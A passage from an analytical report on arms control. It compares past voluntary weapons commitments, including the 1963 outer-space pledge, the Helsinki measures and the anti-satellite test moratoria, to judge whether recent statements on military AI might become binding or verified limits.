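| Weapons in orbit, 1963 | Yes | Only with difficulty | Yes | Binding, few checks |
| Helsinki exercises, 1975 | Yes | Mostly | The Soviet Union resisted inspections until 1986 | Verified, not legally binding |
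| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Yes | Only in part | Yes, but Russia's interest faded | Neither |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | Partly | Damage yes, culprit often not | No | Neither |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Yes | The United States yes, China and Russia no | Verifiable from the start, not legally binding |
| Autonomous weapons, 2019 | No | Rarely | No | Undecided |

Definite wording seems necessary but not sufficient for a voluntary statement to become a binding or verified limit. Both promises that advanced named an act precisely enough that later negotiators could copy or adjust it. The diplomats in Stockholm could lower the Final Act's figure of 25,000 to 13,000, but they would have had no figure to lower if the Act had asked for "appropriate" transparency. The 1991 initiatives were also definite, but they did not advance.

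Legal force and verification appear to depend on different things. The Outer Space Treaty became binding although nobody could inspect a satellite, because neither superpower wanted the banned weapons badly enough to worry much about cheating. Inspections in Europe required something that outsiders could see and a Soviet leader who no longer assumed that foreign visitors were spies. The two presidents were willing to limit tactical warheads but had no practical way to check compliance. By the time inspectors had gained experience with other weapons, Moscow had lost interest.

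A regular forum helps, but governments can keep one going for a decade without producing a limit, as they have with the cyber norms and the CCW. At each meeting, the Helsinki states gave negotiators a more demanding task. The task of the CCW experts in Geneva has also become more definite, but governments have not yet specified in any mandate what the result must prohibit or how anyone would check it.

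On this evidence, the Lima affirmation looks most like the promise about weapons in orbit. Neither government says it wants the capability, so they could make the affirmation binding without giving up much, but verifying it would be harder. A promise on autonomous weapons has worse prospects because the states that would have to accept it already have such weapons or are building them. A narrower promise about something visible, such as keeping armed uncrewed boats away from another navy's ships, would be more like the rules on exercises and anti-satellite tests.

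This evidence does not show how often voluntary statements become limits. Of the four older cases, from outer space to the cyber norms, two advanced and two did not. Even if these were a random sample of all such statements, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 7 and 93 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The sample is not random, since historians remember resolution 1884 largely because a treaty followed, while dozens of summit communiqués that produced no limits are hard to find even in archives. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every public statement on weapons over some period, whatever its outcome, and follow each one for twenty or thirty years. The statements on military AI are too recent to judge by that standard. The oldest date from February 2023, less than four years ago, and the Helsinki states took eleven years to get from a promise of notice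 to the first right of inspection.
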